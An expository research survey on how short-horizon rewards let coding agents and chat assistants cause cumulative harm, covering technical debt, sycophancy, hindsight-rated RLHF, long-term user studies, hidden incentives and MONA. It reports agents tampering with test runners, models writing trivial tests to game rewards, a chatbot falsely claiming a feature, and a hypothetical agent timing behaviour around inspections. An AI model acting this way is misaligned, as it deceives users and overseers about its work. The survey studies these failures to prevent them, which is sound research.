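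Agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often on their own code. When the result also had to pass the tests from all earlier tasks, the gap grew to 14 points. Pan and colleagues then split the pairs by whether the agent's code already failed an earlier test before the new task began:

| Agent's code at the start | Pairs | All tests pass, from developers' code | All tests pass, from agent's code | Change on new task alone |
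|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −5.6 points |
| Fails an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −7.6 points |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | −1.4 points |

Nearly all the harm came from code that was already failing. When the inherited code passed and hadn't already solved the next task, agents did slightly better on their own code, by 2.7 points (95% confidence interval −0.5 to +6.1). Pan and colleagues conclude that the debt consists mainly of failures agents leave behind, rather than code that is harder to maintain.

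Some of these failures are closer to unfinished work than to gradual damage. In 28% of the failing cases, the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding task. The tests were hidden, so the next agent received no warning that anything was broken. But the failures did hinder later work. For example, one agent wrote a function that split text into lines incorrectly, then copied the mistake into its solution to the next task. When it started from the developers' version instead, it solved that task.

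### Why the two studies disagree

In CodeThread, success on the later task fell by about 5 points overall when it built on agent code, even though that code also passed the existing tests before the task began. Pan and colleagues' account implies instead that such code should do no harm.

The tests may serve different purposes in the two studies. In CodeThread, the agent rewrites whole functions, and existing tests often don't cover everything those functions do. Patel and colleagues found many changes in how the agents' versions checked inputs and handled errors. For example, a rewritten function might return an empty value where the human version stopped with an error. Such a change goes unnoticed until a later task depends on the old behavior. Among cases where the attempt succeeded on only one version of the code, such a change multiplied the odds that it was the human version by 1.83.

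The tasks also differ. In SWE-Maintain, developers changed a median of 17 lines in one file per task, and 55 of the 200 later tasks didn't depend on the earlier ones. CodeThread includes larger changes across several files, and its average loss was twice as large for refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does) as for bug fixes. CodeThread also used older language models.

Selection could also explain part of the gap. The passing group in SWE-Maintain contains the cases where the agent had done the earlier work correctly. Agents starting from the developers' code succeeded more than twice as often in this group as in the failing one, so its projects or tasks were easier, and agent code may be harmless mainly where the work is easy.

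SWE-Maintain is too short to rule out slow damage, because each later task inherits only one or two agent changes. The confidence interval includes losses of up to half a point, which is negligible over three tasks. But if such losses simply added up, they would reach 25 to 50 points after a hundred changes. One of Pan and colleagues' examples suggests how this could happen. An agent updated a scheduling program for a new version of Python by correcting only the lines that the current task used, while the developers had made one correction for the whole file. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next. On the third task, the agent's version failed 8 of 10 tests because newer code relied on the developers' file-wide correction.

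### Do code-quality metrics predict later failure?

Measures such as complexity and duplication are easy to compute, so they would be convenient damage penalties. Orlanski and colleagues treat rising erosion as degradation in itself, citing earlier research that links poor structure to higher maintenance costs. However, the two paired studies give little support for using such measures to predict an agent's next failure.

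Patel and colleagues compared the human and agent versions on four standard metrics, two of complexity and two of size. None of the differences predicted which version the later agent would succeed on. Pan and colleagues examined six properties of earlier changes, including size and complexity, in code that passed its tests. None predicted when an agent's own code would hinder the next task. But simpler code did make it more likely that an agent would succeed on its own code after failing on the developers' version.

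An experiment in SlopCodeBench supports the same conclusion. Orlanski and colleagues told three models to avoid a list of bad coding habits. Erosion fell by 34% to 58%, but the share of checkpoints at which all tests passed also fell, by 2.4 percentage points on average. The agents were no better at extending the cleaner code. The longer instructions may have distracted the models, though, so the experiment doesn't test the metric in isolation.

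Differences in study design could explain much of the conflict. CodeThread compares two versions of a few functions inside the same project, so their structure can't differ much. SlopCodeBench follows whole programs for up to eight checkpoints, long enough for much of the code to end up in one function. The statistical tests are also weak. Pan and colleagues had only 36 cases in which an agent's passing code hindered the next task, and Patel and colleagues' estimates are consistent with moderate effects in either direction. Both paired studies also measure the success of agents, and a tangled function that an agent can read in seconds might still take a human programmer a day to understand.

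A better test, which none of these studies includes, would be to take the code from a late checkpoint, clean it up without changing its behavior, and give agents the same next task on both versions.

In *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026) plan to measure how technical debt grows across software releases. Agents will redo fixes that developers made before 2021, and the researchers will compare the two sets of fixes on 110 maintainability metrics. The paper is a registered report, published to set out hypotheses and methods in advance, so it has no results yet. The agent will start each fix from the developers' code as it stood just before that fix. Unless the researchers also carry the agent's changes forward, the study will add up separate fixes without showing how one makes the next harder. It would also need evidence that the metrics predict extra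 maintenance work.

### A score that favors later rounds

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures maintainability by how well the code works as it develops. Each of the benchmark's 100 tasks covers part of a real project's history, 233 days on average. In each of up to 20 rounds, one agent studies the failing tests and writes a short list of requirements, and another changes the code to meet them.

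After round i, the code gets a score aᵢ. The score is 0 if the code passes as many tests as it did at the start, 1 if it passes as many as the developers' final version, and negative if it passes fewer than at the start. The overall score, called EvoScore, is a weighted average over N rounds:

EvoScore = Σ γⁱaᵢ / Σ γⁱ

With γ = 1, every round counts equally. With γ above 1, later rounds count more, the opposite of ordinary discounting. This would make an endless sum of rewards grow without limit, but it causes no trouble in an average over a fixed number of rounds. An invented example shows how it can reverse a ranking:

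| Agent | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Score, γ = 1 | Score, γ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong start, then decline | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Weak start, then progress | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

Chen and colleagues tested 20 models from eight companies. As γ rose, models from MiniMax, OpenAI and DeepSeek fell in the rankings, while the Kimi, GLM and Qwen models rose. Claude and Doubao models stayed roughly where they were. The researchers suggest that the companies' training methods differ in how much they favor quick gains, but have no direct evidence about the training.

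A higher γ doesn't isolate maintainability. An agent may improve late because its early code was easy to extend, or just because it works slowly. As γ grows without limit, only the final round counts. The last round gets the most weight, but the score misses any debt created in it because there is no later round where that debt could appear. A reward that stops at a time limit has the same problem.

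Models often broke working features in the benchmark. Most broke at least one previously passing test in more than three quarters of the tasks, and only two models, both Claude Opus, avoided doing so in more than half. However, the instructions forbid the programming agent to run the tests, so an agent in normal use could catch some of these mistakes. Newer models also always scored higher than older ones from the same company, so the failure rates in all these studies may already be out of date.

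### Regression tests as a reward

If inherited test failures cause most of the later cost, the obvious first step is to penalize regressions, which are failures in something that used to work. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained an open-weight model, Kimi K2.7 Code, on 1,700 tasks, including 1,000 changes to repositories. The reward was the fraction of the required new checks that passed, but it dropped to zero if any test of existing behavior failed. An agent that passed nine of ten new checks but failed one existing test would earn 0, less than the 0.5 earned by an agent that passed five and broke nothing.

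The trained model did significantly better on five sets of tasks, including three released after the researchers had collected the training data. On tasks it newly solved, it avoided mistakes the original model had made, such as breaking existing features. These gains come from the training as a whole, so they can't be credited to the zero rule alone. The tests measured success on new tasks, so they don't establish that the model's code was easier to work on afterwards.

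Regression tests protect only the behavior that someone thought to test, so they would miss many of the changes in error handling that Patel and colleagues found. They also give the agent no credit for repairing old debt that no test detects, such as the outdated instruction.

A learning agent may also interfere with the tests. In training runs that the Qwen Team examined, the agent tampered with the test runner in 8% of attempts and with the tests' expected results in about 4%. After the team added a filter for poor tasks and a monitor for cheating, the share of benchmark tasks that the agent solved by cheating fell from 28.6% to 0.6%.

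### Judgments of quality

Project maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, can consider problems that tests miss. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by the AI evaluation group METR, reports that maintainers would reject roughly half of the test-passing changes written by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. METR notes that the agents had no chance to respond to feedback, as a human contributor would. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, four maintainers reviewed 296 changes, and many of the rejections were because the code didn't work properly, not because of poor style. A merge decision therefore reflects both present errors and the problems a maintainer expects later. Using it as a reward would be one way to train an agent on the approval of an overseer who looks ahead.

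Human review is far too slow for large-scale training, so Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*, used a language model as the reviewer. Their largest runs produced about 25,000 attempts per training update, including some on non-coding tasks. In ordinary training, the agent makes a group of attempts at each task, and every passing attempt gets the same credit, 1 minus the group's average reward. Their method, GAGAR, uses the reviewer to rank the passing attempts by quality, then shifts credit toward the better ones without changing the total.

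Suppose four of eight attempts pass, so each passing attempt would normally get a credit of 0.5. If the reviewer's ranking gives them weights of 1, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.2, their credits become about 0.68, 0.61, 0.58 and 0.14, and the total stays at 2. When the researchers lowered the credit of weak attempts without raising the others to compensate, training became less stable.

After 28 training steps, the agent passed 62.2% of attempts on a benchmark of long tasks, compared with 50.2% for an agent trained the ordinary way. Part of this gap arose because the ordinary agent's score had dropped from 58.5% over the previous eight steps. On 30 of the tasks, a different language model rated the new agent's code 4.03 out of 5, compared with 3.70. But this model used the same five criteria as the reviewer in training, so its ratings only check how well the code met those criteria and don't measure how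 much work the code would cause later. Dong and colleagues did not test whether the code was easier to extend.

Their criteria might even discourage agents from reducing technical debt. The reviewer marks down unrelated refactoring and unnecessary helper functions, which keeps changes small and easy to check. In SWE-CI, however, human developers made larger changes than the models, and their code scored better on a standard maintainability index. Pan and colleagues found that an agent was more likely to benefit from its own earlier change when that change had touched functions the next task needed. A reward for the smallest sufficient change gives no credit for such preparation.

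### Rewarding the next agent's success

The most direct reward would come from the later work itself. After an agent finishes a task, a second agent could attempt another task on the same code, and the first agent's reward would include the second one's success:

R = r + w · p

Here r is the reward for the first task, p is the share of later attempts that succeed, and w is the weight on future work. The second term serves as an end-of-episode value, estimated by trying out the code instead of using a damage formula. This method doesn't require defining a unit of debt, and it can reward improvements as well as penalize damage.

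This reward would be noisy. If about half of later attempts succeed, distinguishing two changes whose later success rates differ by 5.6 percentage points takes roughly 640 later attempts on each. Training can average the noise over many tasks, but every first attempt still needs at least one more agent run. The tests for the later task must also accept any reasonable design. In SWE-Maintain, 26% of the inherited failures involved missing names or mismatched function signatures, and some of these may have occurred only because the agent organized the code differently from the developers.

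If the first agent can predict the later task, it can prepare for that task and neglect everything else. A strong second agent may also cope with code that would stop a weaker one or slow down a person, so a reward based on one fixed agent could mismeasure the technical debt.

Another option is to keep the repository from one task to the next and train on the total reward for the sequence. A broken feature would then reduce the agent's later reward. But *SPROUT* explains that learning from long attempts is inefficient, because one wrong decision can ruin an attempt in which most steps were correct. Its method saves intermediate states of a task and starts new attempts from them. Engineers could use similar snapshots to start several later tasks from the same finished change, so estimating p would take less compute.

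There seems to be no published result from 2026 for an agent whose training reward depends on later agents' success with its code. Mehta and colleagues reward agents for preserving tested behavior, and Dong and colleagues reward them for judged quality, but both give the reward before anyone has tried to build on the code.

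## Assistants trained on immediate approval

A coding agent leaves its damage in a repository. An assistant that gives personal advice can leave it in the user, as a bad decision, a skill that fades or a friendship that weakens. Companies train chat assistants partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which raters compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The company then fits a reward model, a neural network that gives each answer a score r, so that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

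P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

If raters prefer answer A to answer B 73% of the time, A's score ends up about one point higher than B's. Further training makes the assistant more likely to give high-scoring answers. Raters usually judge an answer as soon as they have read it, before anyone has acted on it.

Here an episode is one answer or one conversation, and the state that changes slowly is the user's beliefs, habits, skills and relationships. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, describe a user who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. The answer "They're probably just busy" is comforting and may well be right on any given evening. Repeated over several weeks, it can delay an honest look at the relationship, and ratings of single answers don't measure that delay. Similarly, a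 student who has an assistant solve every exercise could rate each solution highly and still fail the exam.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

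The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favor answers that agree with them. The update also changed the model's memory of past conversations and its use of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

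Before the launch, automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the experienced staff who try out each model thought its behavior felt slightly off, but no launch test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to launch based on the favorable results. The A/B test used some of the same thumbs ratings as the new reward, so it was unlikely to reveal problems with those ratings.

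The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI had seen the problem and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily.

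The episode is good evidence that immediate approval is a poor proxy for an assistant's value to its users, but it does not measure cumulative harm. The update was fully live for only a few days, and neither statement includes data on users' later decisions or wellbeing. The flattery was also visible in individual answers, so a test for sycophancy might have caught it before launch. With slow damage, every individual answer could look acceptable. Long-term satisfaction might not reveal the damage either, because a user can stay pleased for months with an assistant that gives bad advice.

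### Rating the advice after its outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, change the moment at which the rating happens. Their method is reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, and their main test is a chatbot for an online shop whose customers have to ask about the products' features. They collect training data as follows:

1. A simulated customer with a fixed requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, talks to the chatbot.
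2. The customer buys one of three products, or nothing.
3. A language model simulates what happens next, for example whether the product meets the requirement.
4. The customer learns the outcome and only then says which of two shops gave better service.
5. Training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely.

Ordinary RLHF leaves out the third step, so the customer has to guess how the purchase will turn out.

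The formal difference lies in whose beliefs supply the outcome. Let z be the customer's state of mind after the conversation, s the actual state of the world, and EU(s, z) the expected utility of what the customer goes on to do. Then

foresight value = E[EU(s, z)], with s drawn from the customer's beliefs, b(s | z);

hindsight value = E[EU(s, z)], with s drawn from the simulator's beliefs, P(s).

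The chatbot's words affect z, so a false claim can increase the foresight value by raising the customer's hopes. In the hindsight value, z still determines what the customer buys but no longer affects how good the product turns out to be. This holds only if the simulator's predicted outcome doesn't depend on the chatbot's claims.

In one of the test scenarios, for example, television A costs $1,860 and television C costs $1,438, and both have 8K resolution. Television B costs $1,010, but the shop doesn't list its resolution. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, an unsuitable one scores −1, and buying nothing scores 0. Suppose that 20% of sets like B have 8K (an invented figure).

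| Chatbot's answer | Customer buys | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "B has 8K" | B | 1 | −0.6 |
| "A and C have 8K, B is unknown" | C | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The false answer rates slightly higher in foresight, but the true one rates much higher in hindsight. In the actual test, a chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that B had 8K, and the customer bought B. One trained with hindsight recommended C.

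Liang and colleagues trained small open models on 10,000 comparisons for each task. The table shows the shop results for one of these models, Llama 2 7B. Both measures range from −1 to 1.

| When the customer gave the rating | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After a simulation by a larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After a simulation by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

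When a shopping assistant was trained on immediate ratings, customers' satisfaction rose during training while their utility fell, until they would have been much better off buying nothing. The same thing happened with assistants that recommended restaurants and advised on courses.

The researchers then recruited 200 people, each of whom used one of two versions of another model, Llama 3 8B.

| Result with human customers | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
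|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before they saw the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost equally, so a company that collected only those ratings would have had no reason to choose the better one. But the purchases were imaginary, and a typical participant finished in under five minutes. The experiment tests whether raters should know the consequences of one decision, but it doesn't test harm that builds up over many conversations.

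### What the simulator has to get right

Training with hindsight doesn't require a perfect simulator. When the chatbot's own, weaker model simulated the outcomes, utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, which could be chance. Liang and colleagues explain that if the chatbot cannot influence an error in the simulation, the error doesn't reward it for misleading anyone.

They also checked the simulated customers against real ones. In ten scenarios with 30 people each, the language model always preferred the same shop as the human majority, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. Ten scenarios is a small sample, though. If the true rate of agreement were 74%, ten matches in a row would still happen about one time in 20.

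Leaving a consequence out of the simulation causes a bigger problem than random error does. In the main version of the method, customers learn about the product they bought but not about the others. In one test, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with hindsight named only a $950 model, although a $770 model had them too. The customer bought the $950 model and had no way of discovering the omission.

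The length of the simulation matters as well. If it stops after N steps, the error in comparing two policies is at most

γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ),

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. With one step a day and γ = 0.99, a simulated month can leave out up to 73% of the largest possible difference. Reducing that to 5% takes about 300 days. The formula also assumes that the simulation is accurate for the days it does cover.

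In the shop, a table of product features shows whether a purchase was good, but no such table exists for advice about a marriage. To judge that advice, a simulator would have to predict how months of agreeable answers change a person, which researchers have only recently begun to measure.

### Users followed for weeks

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model's internal activations to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for friendship. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults one version to talk with briefly every weekday for four weeks.

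In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. First-session ratings therefore overstated the long-run appeal of warmth, although the warm versions still rated higher. If the gap had kept closing at the same rate, it would have disappeared after about 11 more sessions. The warm versions also left people about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and more interested in future AI companionship.

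The warm versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. Discussing emotional topics left people with slightly worse emotional health than discussing politics did, by 0.06 standard deviations. A comparison with people in a separate study who had only one conversation suggests that the political group had improved and the emotional group had not changed, but the researchers didn't randomly assign people between the two studies.

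*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Participants either had 12 conversations about personal problems with an agreeable, neutral or challenging assistant, or used no assistant. By the end, the agreeable group was less satisfied with their real social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale). They had also become nearly as willing to take a personal problem to the assistant as to friends and family.

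These two groups did not differ significantly in time spent with other people, feeling understood by them, intellectual humility or emotional wellbeing. Two of those were among the main outcomes the researchers had named in advance. Social satisfaction was an exploratory outcome, so that result needs a repeat study. The researchers also chose topics on which uncritical agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so everyday use might have smaller effects.

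A single conversation with an assistant can change what people do. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed their health, career or relationships said they had followed its advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had discussed hobbies. The personal-advice group's wellbeing was slightly lower than the hobby group's right after the conversation and no different at the follow-up. A filter removed potentially harmful answers. Both groups used a chatbot, so the trial can't show how either would have fared without one.

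*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) also had no group without a chatbot. In the study, 992 people received relationship advice from an assistant over five days. Their views of its competence, usefulness and closeness changed mainly with repeated use, whether or not it had personal information about them. In a pilot, the model had sometimes escalated the emotional content of conversations, so the team rewrote its instructions to prevent this.

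These null results rule out large effects over a few weeks, but there could still be slow damage. Kirk and colleagues' 95% confidence interval for the difference in emotional health between users of warm and cold assistants runs from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations. A loss of 0.05 in a month would be hard to notice, but if it recurred every month, it would add up to 0.6 in a year. It is just as possible that people adapt, and the loss may be zero.

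Longer studies have other weaknesses. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for conversations with invented characters, and surveyed them again about a year later. It links sustained companionship use to lower wellbeing through less contact with other people. But only 439 people returned, and 108 of them had stopped using chatbots. The researchers corrected statistically for the dropouts, but they had not assigned chatbot use at random, so people whose social lives were already shrinking may have turned to chatbots more.

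### Asking the user again later

A company could wait for real consequences instead of simulating them. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension called BITE to do this. It prompts the user to rate a conversation on a topic such as shopping, travel or homework, then checks for a related email, such as a booking confirmation. When one arrives, the extension shows the old conversation and prompts the user for a new rating.

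In a two-week trial with eight people, BITE recorded 182 conversations and collected both ratings for 71 of them, on average 44 hours apart. Trust fell in 32 of the 71 pairs and rose in eight. One participant relied on ChatGPT when confidently telling colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned that the policy had been repealed. The statistical evidence is weak (p = 0.045 for trust, with several measures tested), and the 71 pairs are not independent because they came from only eight people. The delay was also short. Homework made up 69% of the recorded conversations, and a second rating after two days is weak evidence of whether a student learned anything.

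BITE collects ratings but doesn't train a model on them. Anderson and colleagues propose that companies offer at least one optional mode trained for long-term wellbeing, and they describe three kinds of training signal, each requiring more resources than the last. The first scores single answers for features that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as encouraging the user to consider another person's perspective. The second is a value model that predicts a conversation's eventual outcome from its first part, much as an end-of-episode value stands in for a machine's future earnings. The third compares whole conversations by their later results, such as less regret. Each needs data on real outcomes, either to check the signal or to supply it.

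Recommendation systems already use predicted outcomes of this kind. According to *GenRec* (2026), a paper on a ranking model at Netflix, long-term measures are noisy and delayed, so the company uses past data to estimate how strongly each kind of viewing correlates with later satisfaction. Training then gives more weight to the kinds with stronger correlations. These correlations can mislead, because people who watch a certain kind of program may be more loyal customers anyway.

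### Noise, privacy and choice

A user's wellbeing also depends on work, health, money and family, so an assistant's effect on it is hard to detect. Suppose one version lowers wellbeing by 0.05 standard deviations over a month of 20 conversations. A company would need to follow about 6,300 randomly assigned users of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting this. A large company could do that, but training has to compare individual conversations. If each conversation contributes a twentieth of the loss, detecting the effect of one takes 400 times as many people, or about 2.5 million for each alternative. Follow-up data are therefore much better suited to choosing between finished models, or to fitting a value model, than to scoring individual answers.

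Collecting the data is intrusive. BITE has to process conversations and emails to match them, and it keeps a record of the websites a person visits. To limit the intrusion, Gebreegziabher and colleagues store the browsing record on the user's computer and ask permission each time to share only the relevant period. Anderson and colleagues accept that outcome data are noisy and sensitive, and want them to be minimal and voluntary. They argue that companies already train on engagement, which may affect users' lives just as much without anyone checking. But with voluntary data, as with the Character.AI survey, the people who answer may differ from those who don't.

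Someone must also decide what counts as wellbeing, and an assistant that overrules its users for their own good would be paternalistic. Rewarding an assistant for users' satisfaction months later could even train it to make users easier to satisfy. Anderson and colleagues propose letting users choose whether the assistant carries out requests, thinks problems through with them or challenges them as a coach would. The assistant would briefly explain any disagreement, and the user could overrule it. They concede that default settings and labels would still steer people.

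An optional mode helps only the people who choose it. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled assistants, one agreeable, one neutral and one challenging, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the agreeable one. Those who did were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. They had exchanged only three messages with each assistant and had not yet acted on the advice, so their choice was also a form of immediate approval.

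## Whether the agent or its reward should look ahead

An engineer who wants an agent to avoid slow damage can give it a long horizon, so that it learns from the eventual damage, or keep the horizon short and put a forecast of that damage into the reward. A long-horizon agent can discover slow damage that its designers didn't foresee, but it can also discover long-term strategies that they wouldn't want. A short-horizon agent avoids only the damage that its reward already penalizes.

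Two changes to the factory machine illustrate these risks. The first adds a setting called rapid starting, which earns 105 per episode. The wear model charges 10 per episode for it, the same as for gentle use. But rapid starts crack a seal that the model leaves out, and the machine fails after 500 episodes. A short-horizon agent chooses rapid starting because it earns 95 after the charge, compared with 90 for gentle use, but the owner actually averages 65. An agent that maximized average reward over many complete lifetimes would learn to run the machine gently, even if nobody knew about the seal.

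Suppose instead that rapid starting is unavailable and the machine has a warranty. The manufacturer replaces a worn-out machine for free if no monthly inspection has found it running hot. A long-horizon agent can run the machine hard for 29 episodes and gently on the day of the inspection, averaging almost 110 per episode and never paying for a replacement. A short-horizon agent that receives a penalty of 40 for each hard episode gains nothing by timing its behavior around inspections.

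### Incentives that short-sighted training hides

A recommendation system that is scored on predicting clicks can improve its score by making better predictions or by changing its audience until their clicks are easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) named the second effect auto-induced distributional shift, which is a change in the data a learning system receives, caused by the system's own behavior. The shift can be welcome, as when a collision alarm leads to fewer collisions. Faster wear on a machine under a particular controller also fits the definition.

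Krueger and colleagues call an incentive present if some behavior would improve the learner's score. It is revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn that behavior more often than chance predicts, and hidden otherwise. It is pursued if the learner actually behaves that way. If an owner adds up the factory's profits over many years but the agent's return covers only one episode's earnings, the incentive to spare the machine is present in the owner's accounts but hidden from the agent.

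The researchers built two simple tests to find out which algorithms keep such incentives hidden. In the first, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average 0, so the best guess for both is 0. But a guess above 0.5 for the first number fixes the second at 0 on the next round. If both numbers have a variance of 1, a guess just above 0.5 raises the expected squared error on the first from 1 to about 1.25 and lowers the later error on the second from 1 to 0. A program fails the test if it learns to make the worse guess to reduce its error on the next round.

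The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action. The table shows its reward at each step.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected on the last step | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated on the last step | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1, much as using the machine gently gives up 10 today and saves 30 later. The agent trains with γ = 0, so it should always defect. Krueger and colleagues are testing whether a learner stays as short-sighted as its designer intended, so they count frequent cooperation as a failure, but the owner of the factory machine would welcome the same result.

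Ordinary learning algorithms almost always passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, a common way to tune a learning algorithm, which trains many learners in parallel and compares their scores at regular intervals. After each comparison, the worst fifth become copies of learners from the best fifth, and the program randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. With large populations and short intervals, the learners often failed the tests.

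No single learner had to look ahead for cooperation to emerge. A learner that usually cooperates has probably just cooperated when its score is taken, so it tends to earn 0, while a habitual defector earns −0.5, and the comparison favors cooperators. Selection can also favor them because it covers a longer period than each learner's training. When an outer program that maximized total reward over each interval replaced population-based training, cooperation appeared only if the interval was longer than one step.

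Setting the discount factor γ to zero doesn't guarantee short-sighted behavior, even in an agent with no outer program. In 10 of 30 runs, Q-learning with γ = 0 learned to cooperate most of the time, though only from a specially chosen starting point. Because the agent usually repeats its last action, it mostly compares the reward of 0 from repeated cooperation with the reward of −0.5 from repeated defection.

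Selection outside the training run could have the same effect on commercial systems. A company might train an assistant on ratings of single answers, then release whichever version keeps the most users over six months. That choice could favor versions that make people dependent, even though each was rewarded only for single answers. Choosing among short-sighted controllers for the factory machine by their lifetime earnings would favor those that are gentle on the machine.

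### Rotating learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy. It runs as many copies of the environment as there are learners and moves every learner to a different copy at each step. A learner that cooperates then raises the next reward of whichever learner takes its place, so cooperating gives it no advantage when the program compares scores.

In the unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behavior to nearly its level under ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten learners compared after every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping also stopped Q-learning from settling on cooperation.

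It did not work in a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article, where showing people an article increases their interest in that kind of article and people who like what they see visit more often. Systems tuned by population-based training became accurate sooner, but they also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, one type of user usually dominated the audience. Above 60% accuracy, systems tuned this way caused more change than ordinary systems with the same accuracy. The simulation's rules make some change inevitable, so the experiment tests only whether the training method adds to it.

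Context swapping had no significant effect on how fast or how far the audience changed under population-based training, and it made learning harder when population-based training wasn't used. Krueger and colleagues think context swapping doesn't suit this environment, because its copies become different over time and the best recommendations in one may be wrong in another. Real audiences also differ from one another in this way, as do worn machines.

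Rotation has another drawback when the hidden consequence is damage. Suppose 20 controllers take turns on 20 factory machines and share the replacement bills equally. A controller that runs every machine hard earns 10 more per episode than the others and causes 30 more in wear. All 20 controllers pay 1.50 each for that wear, so the hard controller always scores 10 more than a gentle one. If the training program copies the best scorers, hard use spreads until every controller averages 70 instead of 90. Rotation removes the incentive to look after an environment along with the incentive to invest in one. A charge for wear in each episode would restore the incentive to look after it.

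### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", combines a short horizon for the agent with a forecast in the reward. The Google DeepMind researchers wanted to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would reject. They were especially concerned with hacks that take several steps, such as the inspection trick, where an early action prepares for a later one and neither would be enough alone.

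In state s, an ordinary agent learns to choose the action a that maximizes

r(s, a) + E[v(s′)],

where v(s′) is the value of the next state, including any rewards that the agent expects to obtain there by cheating. A MONA agent maximizes

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a).

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the approval term, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer can be a person, a written rule or another model, and can spend a long time researching the estimate. But the approval must not depend on what happens after the action. An agent trained this way gains nothing by preparing for a hack that the overseer wouldn't recognize as useful.

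*MONA managed myopia with approval feedback* (Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, 2025) calls the two sources of long-term behavior "foresight-via-optimization" and "foresight-via-reward". It credits the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano with the earlier idea of approval-directed agents.

The paper tests MONA in three settings. In the first two, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash takes two steps per episode. MONA and ordinary training use the same rewards, but only ordinary training lets the second step's reward influence what the model learns to do in the first.

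In the first experiment, the model writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. The reward for the tests depends on whether they are valid and correct, not on how much of the problem they cover. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, and then code that did little more than pass them. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA model had a lower measured reward but solved more of the real problem. The setting is somewhat artificial, because the researchers had first told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had room to improve it.

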